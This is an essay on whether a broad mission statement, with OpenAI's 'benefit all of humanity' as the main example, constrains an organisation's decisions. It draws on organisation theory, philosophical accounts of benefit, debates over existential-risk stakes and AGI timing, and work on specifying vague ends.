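# Can a broad mission such as "benefit all of humanity" constrain an organisation's decisions?

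## What does it mean for a mission to constrain a decision?

A mission statement is a sentence or paragraph in which an organisation publicly states what it exists to do. Many companies, charities, universities and government agencies write theirs so broadly that almost any decision could count as serving the mission. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has one of the broadest missions, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which sets out the mission and the principles for carrying it out, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

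OpenAI's mission presumably rules out building AGI in order to harm people, but its wording offers little guidance beyond that. It does not even require OpenAI to build AGI, since the company says it will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. The wording alone does not settle whether OpenAI may accept a particular investor or keep a particular result secret. A university devoted to the advancement of knowledge faces the same difficulty, and scholars were studying it in hospitals and government agencies decades before AI companies existed.

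### What a mission statement is for

Part of the difficulty is that organisations want a mission statement to do several things. They want it to give direction, and EBSCO's *Mission and vision statements* says a good one gives employees and customers a sense of common purpose. They also want it to attract recruits, some of whom will turn down better pay elsewhere for work they believe in, and to give the organisation legitimacy. *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee, 2006) restates an old argument from organisation theory that an organisation survives only if its goals appeal to the people whose contributions keep it going. Mission wording can also have legal force. If a charity or company writes its purposes into its founding documents, its directors have to take account of them, but the version on its website may not bind anyone.

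A mission must be specific to direct decisions, but broad wording helps it gain legitimacy. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, gives the example of the political slogan "All Americans are entitled to health care", which offends nobody. To guide a budget, the goal would have to specify where the money will come from and which other goals will go without funding, and many voters would dislike it for that reason. Kerr calls the slogan high in acceptance and low in quality. He argues that voters claim to want the detail, then punish the candidates who supply it. His essay relies on examples and does not measure how often this happens, but the incentive he describes applies to anyone who needs broad support, as an organisation's founders usually do.

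### The counterfactual test

A mission constrains an organisation when it rules out, or makes harder to take, at least one option that the organisation would otherwise have taken. The test is whether the organisation would have acted differently without the mission if everything else had stayed the same.

Suppose a charity's stated purpose is to improve the lives of the children in its city. It owns a playground, and a developer offers to buy the land. If the trustees refuse because of this purpose, when they would otherwise have sold, the purpose has constrained their decision. It has also constrained their decision if it leads them to accept a lower price from a buyer who will keep the playground. If they would have refused the developer anyway, for example because the neighbours had threatened to sue, their decision is consistent with the purpose but not constrained by it.

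A mission can therefore exclude many options without constraining any decision. The charity may not spend its money on a yacht club for its trustees, but if no trustee ever wanted one, the exclusion has made no difference. The mathematics of optimisation calls such a requirement "slack", as opposed to "binding". Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decisions in organisations, used the diet problem as an illustration. The problem is to find the cheapest combination of foods that meets a list of nutritional requirements. If the cheapest diet already contains twice the necessary vitamin C, the vitamin C requirement is slack, and removing it leaves the diet unchanged. If the diet contains exactly the minimum amount of protein, the protein requirement is binding, and removing it will usually allow a cheaper diet.

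Real decisions have to satisfy many requirements at once, and Simon argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that the whole list of requirements, rather than any single item, deserves to be called the organisation's goal. In the diet example, a planner could look for the cheapest diet that is nutritious enough or the most nourishing diet within a fixed budget, so either cost or nutrition can be treated as the goal and the other as a side condition. The theory is commonly applied to profit. According to TheorizeIt's summary, *Administrative behavior, theory of*, firms must reach some critical level of profit and then give priority to other ends. On this view, a mission is one requirement among others, such as meeting the payroll, obeying the law and keeping funders' support, and one can ask whether it ever settles a decision.

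The political scientist Edward Banfield came close to the same view in *Ends and Means in Planning*. He distinguished the ends a planner is actively pursuing from background ends that the planner cannot sacrifice without loss. A man who burns down his house to get rid of the rats achieves the end he was pursuing but loses his house, which was a background end. A broad mission may matter mostly as a background end. People would not consult it when choosing among projects, but they would notice if a project destroyed it.

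Simon also distinguished between using a requirement to generate options and using it to test them. A company with a mission about AGI will look for projects in AI and will probably never think of running hotels. That influence is real, and in a thin sense it passes the counterfactual test, but the company could still approve every AI project anyone proposes.

The test is hard to apply because nobody can rerun history without the mission. Investigators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as minutes from before the decision, the conduct of similar organisations with different missions, and money that the organisation gave up. It is also unclear what "without the mission" means. It could mean that OpenAI deletes the mission statement from its website tomorrow, in which case little might change for months. It could also mean that OpenAI never had the mission, but then some of its staff would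 never have joined, and the comparison would be with a different company. For a single decision, the fairest comparison is probably with the same people under the same pressures, but with the mission no longer counting as a reason.

### Logic, motive and enforcement

A mission can make that difference by three routes, and an organisation may have one of them without the others.

A mission can constrain a decision logically when one of the available options contradicts it. OpenAI's Charter contains an example, though not in the mission sentence. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. People can argue about whether a rival is value-aligned, but they can still describe a breach, which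 would occur if the rival qualified and OpenAI kept competing with it. A breach of the commitment to benefit humanity is much harder to describe without first settling what benefits humanity.

A mission can influence decisions by motivating the people who believe in it. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) discusses Simon's account of how an organisation gets its members to decide as it wishes. Loyalty and training shape an employee's own judgment, while authority imposes a decision that someone else has made. If an engineer joined for the mission and refuses to work on a project she thinks contrary to it, the mission has influenced her through loyalty. A vaguely worded mission can still have this effect, but the vagueness may keep her from persuading an equally loyal colleague who thinks the project fits the mission.

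Whether a mission constrains an organisation also depends on whose motives it affects. Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018), in *Organizational goals*, credit Richard Cyert and James March with the observation that people have goals and collectivities do not. In Cyert and March's theory, a firm is a coalition of managers, shareholders, employees and others, and its goals emerge from their continuing bargaining. A mission that motivates half the staff therefore constrains the organisation only as far as that half can get its way in the bargaining.

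Enforcement requires someone outside the decision who can hold the organisation to its mission, such as a court, a regulator, a board or a funder who can withdraw. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in another party's interest, and ordinarily that party, or someone acting for it, can complain of a breach. Humanity has no obvious way to do so. Enforcement also depends partly on logic, because the enforcer must show that a decision departs from the mission, and a broad mission gives the defendant an answer to almost any charge. But if directors must give written reasons or sit through a hearing, the mission may make an option slower and more expensive even if nobody establishes what its words mean.

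### Kinds of imprecision

How far a mission can constrain decisions by logic depends on how its wording is imprecise, and "broad" covers several kinds of imprecision. A general term covers many different things but can have clear limits. A press that exists to publish books may publish cookery or theology, but bicycles are clearly not books. A vague term has borderline cases. A charity for the elderly can clearly help a woman of ninety and clearly can't run a nursery for toddlers, but a man of sixty-one may or may not count as elderly. An ambiguous phrase has several distinct meanings, as "a free press" can mean an uncensored press or a newspaper that costs nothing. Other terms are contested because people have different values. Two people who both want to promote justice can understand each other and still disagree about what justice requires. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called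 such concepts "essentially contested".

Founders can remove an ambiguity by picking one meaning, and can make "elderly" less vague by setting a minimum age. They can leave a general term as it is if they wanted wide discretion. But defining a contested term takes a side in the dispute, and people who reject that side will dispute the definition too. A vague purpose has borderline cases but can still rule out other actions, as the charity's purpose of helping the elderly rules out opening the nursery.

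Public administration scholars use "ambiguity" more loosely, to cover nearly all of this. Lee adopts Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey's definition, by which a goal is ambiguous to the extent that it "allows leeway for interpretation". There may be leeway in turning the goal into instructions, in judging progress towards it, or in ranking several goals against one another. Lee measured leeway in judging progress by the share of an agency's performance indicators that were subjective or counted work done instead of results. Among 115 US federal agencies, those that drew more attention from Congress, the president and the media had more of this leeway, and more leeway in ranking their goals. This fits the idea that breadth helps to win acceptance, but it is only a correlation. Agencies with inherently difficult jobs might both attract more attention and rely more on subjective or work-based indicators.

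### What organisations state and what they pursue

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) that understanding an organisation requires looking at the goals in its operating policies. He distinguished official goals, which appear in charters, annual reports and executives' speeches, from operative goals, which are the ends that an organisation's actual policies pursue. Official goals, in a passage that Kerr quotes, are "purposely vague and general". They leave open how to achieve them and which goals take priority, and operative goals settle both.

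Perrow's main example was the voluntary general hospital. Every hospital has to raise capital, win acceptance in its community, secure skilled staff and coordinate their work, and the most pressing of these tasks changes as medicine and the hospital develop. Whoever controls the most pressing task gains power. This is likely to be the trustees when money is short and the doctors when advanced medicine is scarce. What the hospital pursues changes with who holds power, while its official goal of caring for the sick can stay the same.

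If an organisation's operative goals, the ones it actually pursues, change while its official goal stays the same, that is some evidence that the official goal isn't determining its decisions. But inferring operative goals from decisions can become circular. If every decision reveals a goal, no decision can ever depart from the organisation's goals, and the idea explains nothing. An operative goal is useful as an explanation only if it is inferred from one set of decisions and predicts another.

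James March and Simon made a different distinction in *Organizations* (1958), calling a goal operational when people have an agreed way to tell whether a course of action serves it. Promotion of the general welfare was their example of a goal that fails this condition. "Testable" is a less confusing word, since some textbooks, including OpenStax's *Goals or outcome statements*, use "operational" for roughly what Perrow meant by "operative". A goal can be testable without being operative, as when a hospital publishes a target of treating 5 per cent more patients and ignores it. It can also be operative but not testable, as when a university devotes itself to prestige without any agreement on how to measure it.

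The distinction mattered to March and Simon because it affects how groups settle disagreements. People who share a testable goal can resolve a dispute by analysis, because they can find out which option serves the goal better. If they share only an untestable goal, they will bargain instead, unless they also share more definite goals beneath it. This explains how everyone in an organisation can sincerely endorse its mission while its decisions go to whoever has the most bargaining power.

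DKT International's *Charities Need a Bottom Line Too* (2025) applies much the same standard to charities. It describes broad statements of purpose as "only concepts". It argues that alleviating poverty is an idea and building clinics is a process, but higher income for a named population is a goal because someone can check whether it has happened. DKT sells subsidised contraceptives, so it can count its results more easily than most charities. A human rights organisation could accept the argument and still not know what to count.

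### Goals of convenience

The trustees of the children's charity could sell the playground and call the sale an investment in education, or keep it and call that a commitment to play. When a purpose can be used to justify either choice, they can choose on other grounds and then interpret the purpose to fit. A goal of convenience is one that an organisation chooses, interprets or rewrites to justify a decision it already favours on other grounds. The phrase is modelled on "marriage of convenience" and is not an established term in philosophy or organisation theory.

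A mission constrains a decision if the organisation would have decided differently under a different mission. A goal is one of convenience if the organisation would have chosen another goal, or reinterpreted the old one, had it favoured a different decision.

This need not involve lying. Suppose the charity's director wants to sell because the pension fund has a shortfall. She would be lying if she told the trustees that the money would pay for tutors, knowing that it would go to pensions. But if she first finds the sale attractive and then comes to believe that the charity's purpose was mainly education all along, she says nothing she thinks is false. Psychologists have run experiments on how readily people change their beliefs in this way.

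A new reading of the purpose can also be legitimate. The director, who had opposed selling the playground, might drop her opposition after a survey shows that hardly any children use it. Her reading of the purpose would have changed along with her decision, but she would still have opposed the sale if the survey had found crowds of children.

In goal displacement, by contrast, an organisation comes to pursue its means, its rules or its own survival instead of its original end. This can happen without anyone having a decision to justify. Kerr gives the example of university grades, which began as a means of getting students to learn but now matter more to students than the learning, because graduate schools and employers reward grades. Nobody had to reinterpret the purpose of a university for this to happen. If a university where this had happened then rewrote its mission around "student success"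 to justify the result, it would have added a goal of convenience to the displacement.

An outsider can help identify a goal of convenience by checking whether the organisation's interpretation of its mission existed before the decision became attractive, and whether the organisation has ever applied the same interpretation to a decision it disliked. Timing alone is weak evidence, because an organisation may have had no reason to interpret its purpose before a specific event, such as an offer to buy the playground.

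## What does "benefit all of humanity" rule out?

People can reasonably disagree about the meaning of "ensure", "benefits", "all" and "humanity" in OpenAI's mission. If each word had only two possible meanings, the mission could be read in sixteen ways. Some readings rule out almost everything a large company might do, and others rule out very little.

### Benefit compared with what?

Benefiting people means leaving them better off than some baseline, and the mission does not specify which one. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for harm, but it is the same for benefit. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, describes the counterfactual account as probably the most widely held, but thinks it has serious problems. On this account, an act benefits someone if she is better off than she would have been without it. Zhou (2024), in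 *What it means for an event to harm*, defends an account with a historical baseline, which is how well off the person was beforehand. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor with money that would otherwise have paid for a second teacher. If a pupil then knows more than she did last year but less than the teacher would have taught her, the purchase has benefited her by the historical baseline and harmed her by the counterfactual one.

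Even a counterfactual baseline leaves open which alternative to compare an act with. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (Norcross, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can push one of 100 buttons. Button 99 causes a victim terrible pain, lower numbers cause less, and button 0 causes none. If the agent pushes nothing, the victim suffers slightly more than with button 99, so pushing 99 benefits the victim compared with doing nothing. But if a bystander would have pushed 0 had the agent never been there, pushing 99 harms the victim compared with the agent's absence. Norcross argues that the context of a conversation settles which alternative people have in mind, and that in this case almost everyone would compare 99 with 0.

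With AGI, the context makes it much less clear what a benefit should be measured against. AGI from OpenAI might leave people better off than AGI from a reckless competitor, but worse off than AGI from a more careful OpenAI. If the company may choose the reckless competitor as its baseline, it can describe almost any release as a benefit.

### Each person or the total?

If "all of humanity" means every individual, a decision serves the mission only if it leaves nobody worse off. Hardly any large decision meets that standard. A cheap translation service may help millions of travellers, but it takes work from some translators. Withholding it would protect those translators but leave the travellers worse off than they could have been.

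The timing of AGI raises the same problem on a larger scale. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Young, comfortable people would do better with a later date. Whatever date a developer chooses, some people would have been better off with another.

"All of humanity" could also mean humanity taken as a whole. On this total reading, a decision serves the mission if the gains add up to more than the losses, regardless of who gains or loses. This forbids very little, because a large enough gain for some people can make up for any loss to others. A stricter version would require the option with the largest net gain, which in principle leaves only one option unless there is a tie. But applying it would require estimating each option's effects on about eight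 billion people, and those estimates would be easy to dispute.

On intermediate readings, the mission might require the best result for the worst-off group, or only that everyone receive some benefit, however small. A translator who loses her job but can use a free chatbot has benefited in the second sense.

A speaker can switch between these readings without noticing. "Everyone will benefit" sounds like a promise to each person, but when the translator complains, the speaker can reply that society gains overall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses several standards in one short document, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wants "everyone" to be able to have an excellent life and AI to reach "as many people as possible". He also says that "most people" could live more meaningful lives and that "society as a whole" will benefit. These are partly hopes, and he doesn't offer them as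 definitions of the mission. But he restates the mission without choosing among them, so he can answer an objection based on one standard by using another.

### People now or people later?

"Humanity" may mean the people alive today, or it may include everyone who could live in the future. The choice can change how much weight to give speed relative to safety. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who wants the greatest total well-being, counting all possible future people, should always put safety ahead of speed, because extinction would prevent so many future lives that delay matters little in comparison. Someone concerned mainly with existing people has to balance the two, because some of those people will die of old age during a delay.

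In 2026 Bostrom considered whether to launch a superintelligence if only existing people count. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

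This result concerns average life expectancy, and Bostrom's later models add considerations such as risk aversion, which often favour waiting longer. In the comments on the online version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he also wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. Another commenter there expected people to quote the paper in a "motte-and-bailey way", advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when someone objects.

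### Does "ensure" require certainty?

If "ensure" means "make certain", OpenAI cannot carry out its mission. Altman writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". Abandoning AGI would not provide certainty either. As Bostrom notes, about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, and humanity would still face other dangers. A demand for certainty would therefore rule out every option, including doing nothing, and people who still have to choose would soon ignore it.

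In international law, "ensure" can have a weaker meaning. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies. These states have a responsibility to "ensure" that the companies follow the rules. According to the American Society of International Law, the chamber treated this as an obligation of conduct rather than of result. A state must take proper care to prevent breaches, but it does not automatically breach its own obligation whenever a company breaks a rule.

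A duty of care can still be demanding if it comes with definite rules. According to the tribunal's press release (ITLOS, 2011), a sponsoring state must take care that the company carries out an environmental impact assessment, and anyone can check whether an assessment exists. OpenAI's mission includes no comparable step. If "ensure" only requires proper care, the mission probably rules out recklessness, but people will disagree about what counts as reckless.

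### Why extra readings only add permissions

Suppose an organisation has a list of options and a list of admissible readings of its mission, meaning interpretations that a reasonable person could accept. Under each reading, every option has a score, and the option with the highest score wins. If the organisation can defend a decision by citing any admissible reading, it may choose any option that wins under at least one of them.

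Let W(r) be the set of winners under reading r. The permitted set is the union of W(r) over all admissible readings, so admitting another reading can add to the permitted set but never remove anything from it.

In the following invented example, a company has built a powerful AI model. The company can let anyone download the model for free (open release), sell access to the public, delay the release, or sell the model to a single customer under an exclusive contract. The scores are out of ten.

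| Option | Total benefit | Worst-off group | Long-run safety | "A trusted developer must lead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Paid access | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Delay | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Exclusive contract | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose at first that the only acceptable readings of the mission are to maximise total benefit, to help the worst-off group and to protect long-run safety. Paid access produces the most total benefit, open release does the most for the worst-off group, and delay is best for long-run safety. The mission therefore excludes only the exclusive contract, and it constrains the company only if the company would otherwise have signed that contract.

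Suppose an executive argues that AGI will benefit humanity only if a trusted developer stays ahead, and that the exclusive contract would pay for this. If the company allows this reading, the contract scores best under it, and the mission no longer rules out any option. If the company had chosen total benefit as its reading before looking at the options, the mission would have ruled out everything except paid access. If it chooses a reading only after seeing the scores, the mission can become a goal of convenience.

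The executive's reading resembles a passage in OpenAI's Charter, where OpenAI states that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. But OpenAI also promises there to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and a colleague could cite that promise against her. What the mission rules out therefore depends heavily on who decides which readings are acceptable. Philosophers have proposed several ways of choosing among competing readings.

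Letting an organisation rely on any single reading may be too lenient. A stricter rule would require an option to be good enough under every reading. If the minimum score is 4, paid access is the only option in the table that passes, with or without the executive's reading. Under this rule, an extra reading can remove options but can never add one. Having many readings therefore makes a mission permissive only if one favourable reading is enough to justify an option. However, the stricter rule may rule out every option, as it does in the table when the minimum is 6.

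The company can also add a reading in good faith. Suppose it finds a compromise that scores 8 on total benefit, 8 for the worst-off group and 8 on long-run safety. Under each of those readings another option scores 9, so the compromise never wins. Many people would still choose it. A further reading that averages the three scores would permit the compromise, and the company could have a good reason to adopt that reading.

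### Disputed forecasts

People who agree on a reading may still disagree about what will happen. Delay scores 9 on long-run safety in the table, which makes sense if the company would use the time to make its model safer. But someone who expects a less careful competitor to take the lead in the meantime might give delay a 2, and paid access would then win with a 5. Bostrom lists this danger among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If both forecasts are credible, they have the same effect as two readings of the mission, and the company can defend either delay or paid access on grounds of safety alone.

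In Bostrom's models, the goal is always to get the most out of the remaining lives of existing people, but the best launch date depends on forecasts of the initial risk and of how fast safety research will reduce it. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. At higher risks, it is typically best to wait for some years, though fewer than ten. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, it is best never to launch. Very fast progress on safety favours an early launch because the danger soon falls, and very slow progress usually does too because waiting achieves little.

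Altman relies on a forecast of this kind when he explains why OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute" (computing power) while its revenue is relatively small. He attributes the purchases to a belief in "universal prosperity", which he expects cheaper AI infrastructure to help spread. A critic could share that goal but expect the purchases to concentrate wealth.

A forecast can turn out to be false, unlike an interpretation of the mission. If an organisation publishes its forecast before a decision, critics can check it later, but by then the organisation has usually carried out the decision.

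### Very large stakes

Forecasts leave even more room for argument when the stakes are enormous. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that our region of the universe could support about 10²³ human beings, if around ten billion could live near each star. On that estimate, each second of delay in settling the region loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this loss seems to be an argument for speed. His reason was that a delay loses only a small part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

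This argument would constrain decisions severely if everyone knew how each action affected the risk. People could rank all the options by Bostrom's maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", and few other considerations could change the order. In practice they have to guess at the probabilities, and with stakes this large, a guess that an action would slightly reduce the risk can outweigh any ordinary drawback.

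Suppose the company in the invented example wants to sign the exclusive contract. It claims that the revenue will keep a careful developer in the lead, and that this will raise humanity's chance of survival by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. In a later paper, Bostrom used a deliberately modest figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. Multiplying the two gives 10⁸, so the contract would be worth a hundred million lives, far more than the harm anyone would expect from an ordinary business deal. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so an opponent could claim with equal confidence that the contract lowers the chance of survival by the same amount. The same calculation would then show a loss of a hundred million lives.

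Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations greatly exaggerate the stakes. Bostrom's modest scenario has humanity surviving for another billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. For this chance to reach even one in 100 million, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent. A reduction that sounds tiny therefore requires humanity to become far safer and stay so for millions of centuries that nobody alive today controls.

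Thorstad also argues that these calculations often leave out other dangers. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average, so preventing one catastrophe adds far less than a billion years to humanity's future. When he applied this correction to a published estimate for a programme against biological threats, the cost of saving a year of life rose from between $0.125 and $5 to between $50 and $200, on the assumptions most favourable to the programme.

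Defenders of the large-stakes argument can reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad acknowledges that the value of reducing risk would then remain high. Some philosophers object to the argument for a different reason. They think tiny probabilities of huge outcomes should not dominate a decision.

Thorstad's corrections make it harder to justify a decision by claiming a tiny change in probability, but they do not help against larger claims. The company could claim that its contract would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and outsiders would still have no good way to check. A reduction of that size would be worth about eight million lives, even counting only people alive today.

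### Does anyone assert the opposite?

A quicker way to check whether a mission has content is to reverse it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, described this test in a short essay, *Applause Lights* (2007). He recalls asking a conference speaker who had called for AI to develop democratically how the process would settle conflicts between interest groups. By his account, the speaker did not know. Yudkowsky concluded that the word "democratic" had worked like a studio's applause sign.

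Yudkowsky tests a statement by negating it and seeing whether the result sounds like something a person might say. "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" becomes "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI". Since that sounds absurd, the audience probably learns nothing new from the original. OpenAI's mission does badly on this test, because hardly anyone says that AGI should not benefit all of humanity. Yudkowsky wrote a mock speech made up entirely of such statements, including one that the benefits of advanced technology should "accrue to as many individuals as possible, rather than being restricted to a few".

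He allowed that such a sentence may be useful for introducing a topic or leading to a specific proposal, and objected mainly when no specifics follow. OpenAI's mission sentence introduces a Charter that contains some specifics. The Charter's commitment to stop competing with a qualifying rival easily passes the test, since many companies would openly say that they intend to keep competing.

A more important limitation here is that the test shows only whether people would say the opposite, while a rule can forbid things that people do without defending them. Nobody argues that a club's treasurer should spend the members' subscriptions on his own holidays, so the rule against it is a platitude, but it still excludes something that treasurers are sometimes tempted to do.

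The result also depends on what counts as the opposite of the mission. "AGI should harm humanity" has almost no supporters, but "AGI should benefit our shareholders first" is close to what an ordinary company might say about its products, and a politician might well say "AGI should benefit our country first". The mission rules out the last two if they describe the final purpose of AGI. OpenAI adds in its Charter that it will act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that "could compromise broad benefit".

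So the mission rules out open favouritism and private enrichment as ends in themselves. An executive could not justify the exclusive contract by saying it would make her and her colleagues rich, and still claim to be serving all of humanity. But she could justify it by saying the money would pay for safety research. The mission would stop her from signing only if that argument failed to convince the people who have to approve the contract.

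## Can a vague purpose guide decisions by being made specific?

The executive was looking for a reading of the mission that would let her sign the exclusive contract. Someone with no stake in the contract could instead ask which reading has the best support. Several philosophers have argued that people can reason from a vague purpose to a definite course of action. If they are right, a broad mission can guide anyone who wants it to.

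### Duties that leave room for choice

Immanuel Kant thought some moral requirements are inexact by nature. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he distinguished narrow duties, which require particular acts, from wide duties, which require a person to adopt an end. Repaying a debt is a narrow duty because the debtor knows whom to pay, how much and when. Beneficence, the duty to help others, is a wide duty. It requires everyone to make the happiness of others one of their ends, but it sets no exact amount of help and lets them decide whom to help and how.

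Kant held that this latitude lets one duty limit another, as when someone gives less to strangers because her parents need her, but that it does not permit exceptions. A person who could easily help others and never does has not adopted their happiness as an end, so she has failed in her duty even though nobody can say which act she owed to whom.

Kant's readers disagree about how much discretion he leaves people in helping others. On the "rigorist" interpretation, a person may not pass up a chance to help just to pursue a personal interest unrelated to morality. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (Galvin, 2025) defends the "latitudinal" interpretation, on which she may, so she could sometimes buy a concert ticket with money she might have given away.

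Suppose a health charity exists to "relieve suffering". On the latitudinal view, it could turn down a request for hospice nurses and spend the money on a new office, and that decision alone would be little evidence that it lacked this purpose. If it turned down every such request for ten years and built ten offices, it could no longer claim to have the purpose. A wide purpose can therefore exclude a pattern of decisions without excluding any one of them. But the pattern takes years to show, and trustees who sincerely want to relieve suffering still have to decide this spring whether to fund nurses or a scanner.

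### Deliberating about ends

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about how to achieve an end, not about the end itself. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Many philosophers influenced by David Hume go further and hold that people can use reason to find the means to what they want, but not to decide what to want. If they are right, the trustees can calculate the cost of nurses and scanners but cannot use reason to decide what "relieve suffering" should mean.

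Aurel Kolnai rejected this view in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". He argued that choosing a means usually affects other things a person cares about, so she has to consider how much each matters to her, and in doing so she is already deliberating about ends.

David Wiggins argued in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975) that readers had misunderstood Aristotle, because the Greek phrase often translated as "means" covers anything that contributes to an end, including its parts. A drug contributes to pain relief by causing it, while a swim in the sea contributes to a good holiday by being part of it. Someone who wants an interesting holiday usually knows how to book trains and hotels, but has difficulty working out what would count as interesting for her, given her money and companions. The trustees are in much the same position, since they know how to hire nurses and buy a scanner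 but have to work out what would count as fulfilling their purpose. Wiggins doubted that any formula could replace judgment here, but he thought the judgment could be better or worse.

### What counts as a specification

Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, made the idea more exact. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or norms. He presents it as an alternative both to deducing an answer from a rule and to looking for means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends people start with are not "absolute", meaning they need not cover every possible act. "Relieve suffering" does not require a nurse to relieve all suffering whatever the consequences, so the trustees can add detail to it without contradicting it.

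In an earlier paper, "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990), Richardson set out three conditions for one norm to be a specification of another. Both must be of the same type, such as two aims or two prohibitions. The new norm must add relevant detail about such things as who, what, when, where, why or by what means. Finally, if both norms are treated as having no exceptions, anything that satisfies the new one must also satisfy the original.

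"Relieve the pain of people in this county who are dying" meets these conditions. "Increase our income" does not, because the charity could grow richer without relieving anyone's suffering. More income may be a useful means, but it isn't a version of the purpose. "Vaccinate children against measles" is harder to classify, because vaccination prevents suffering that has not begun and "relieve" may or may not include prevention. The subset condition excludes some candidates outright, but in cases like this the trustees must decide what the original words mean before they can apply it.

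Specification can also resolve a conflict between two commitments. Suppose the charity's nurses aim to respect patients' choices as well as to relieve suffering. A dying man is in pain that only heavy sedation would end, but he would rather stay awake to talk to his daughters. The nurses could specify their aim as relieving the suffering that patients want relieved, rather than weigh the two commitments by intuition, which Richardson faults for "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Leaving the man awake would then be consistent with both commitments, and the revised aim would also require them to sedate the next patient if she asks for it. It would not settle how to treat an unconscious patient, so they would have to specify it again.

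Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, takes that passage from Richardson and describes how the method entered medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the field's most influential textbook around four broad principles: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. In the first editions, they resolved conflicts by weighing the principles against one another. Later they made the principles more specific to avoid most conflicts, and kept weighing for the rest. Furlan argues that no finite list could state every exception to a moral principle. If he is right, the trustees will never finish specifying their purpose, and they could do it well or badly in each new case.

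### Choosing among specifications

A broad purpose has many possible specifications. The charity could relieve the pain of the dying or the loneliness of people with dementia, and both would count as relieving suffering. Richardson's standard for choosing among specifications is coherence, meaning how well each one fits the other ends and judgments that people accept after reflection.

Richardson's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this approach to John Rawls. When a judgment about a case conflicts with a principle, people sometimes revise the judgment, and sometimes revise the principle because the judgment seems more secure. They aim for a set of commitments that are consistent and also support one another.

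Suppose the trustees believe that patients with the same needs should get the same help whatever their income. They also want to avoid duplicating what the public hospital does, and they agree that paying for night nurses last winter was one of the best things the charity has done. They are now considering a scanner for a private clinic. It would relieve suffering by sparing some patients weeks of anxiety, but it would serve people who can pay, and the hospital already has one. "Care at home, at night, for dying people of any income" fits the trustees' other commitments much better. It also helps explain why the night nurses were valuable, since nobody else was there at that hour.

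The words "relieve suffering" narrowed the choice only in combination with the trustees' other commitments, much as Simon thought that a whole list of requirements, rather than any single item on it, directs an organisation. But the purpose did help narrow the choice. In Richardson's view, the end for which someone acts partly indicates what she will not do. Trustees who raise money to relieve suffering will refuse a gift if the donor wants them to ration painkillers in return.

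Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, extends the account to the ends that Kant considered obligatory. The same reasoning could therefore help someone decide what beneficence requires of her, even though Kant did not say how much she must do.

### Appealing to a concept

If the charity's founders were thinking only of physical pain when they wrote "suffering" a century ago, trustees who now want to treat depression may seem to be replacing the founders' purpose with their own.

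The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against this way of understanding broad words in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. Suppose, he wrote, that he tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply his instruction to situations he never thought of. If one of the children convinces him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered the case all along.

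Dworkin called this an appeal to the concept of fairness rather than to a particular conception of it. A group shares the concept if its members agree on many standard cases of unfairness and judge other cases against them. Its members have different conceptions if they have different theories of why the standard cases are unfair, and so disagree about the controversial ones. A parent could lay down a conception by listing rulings on controversial cases, or by telling the children to follow Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A parent who just says "be fair" makes the children responsible for working out their own conception. This does not give them "a discretion to act as they like", because they are trying to meet a standard and may fail.

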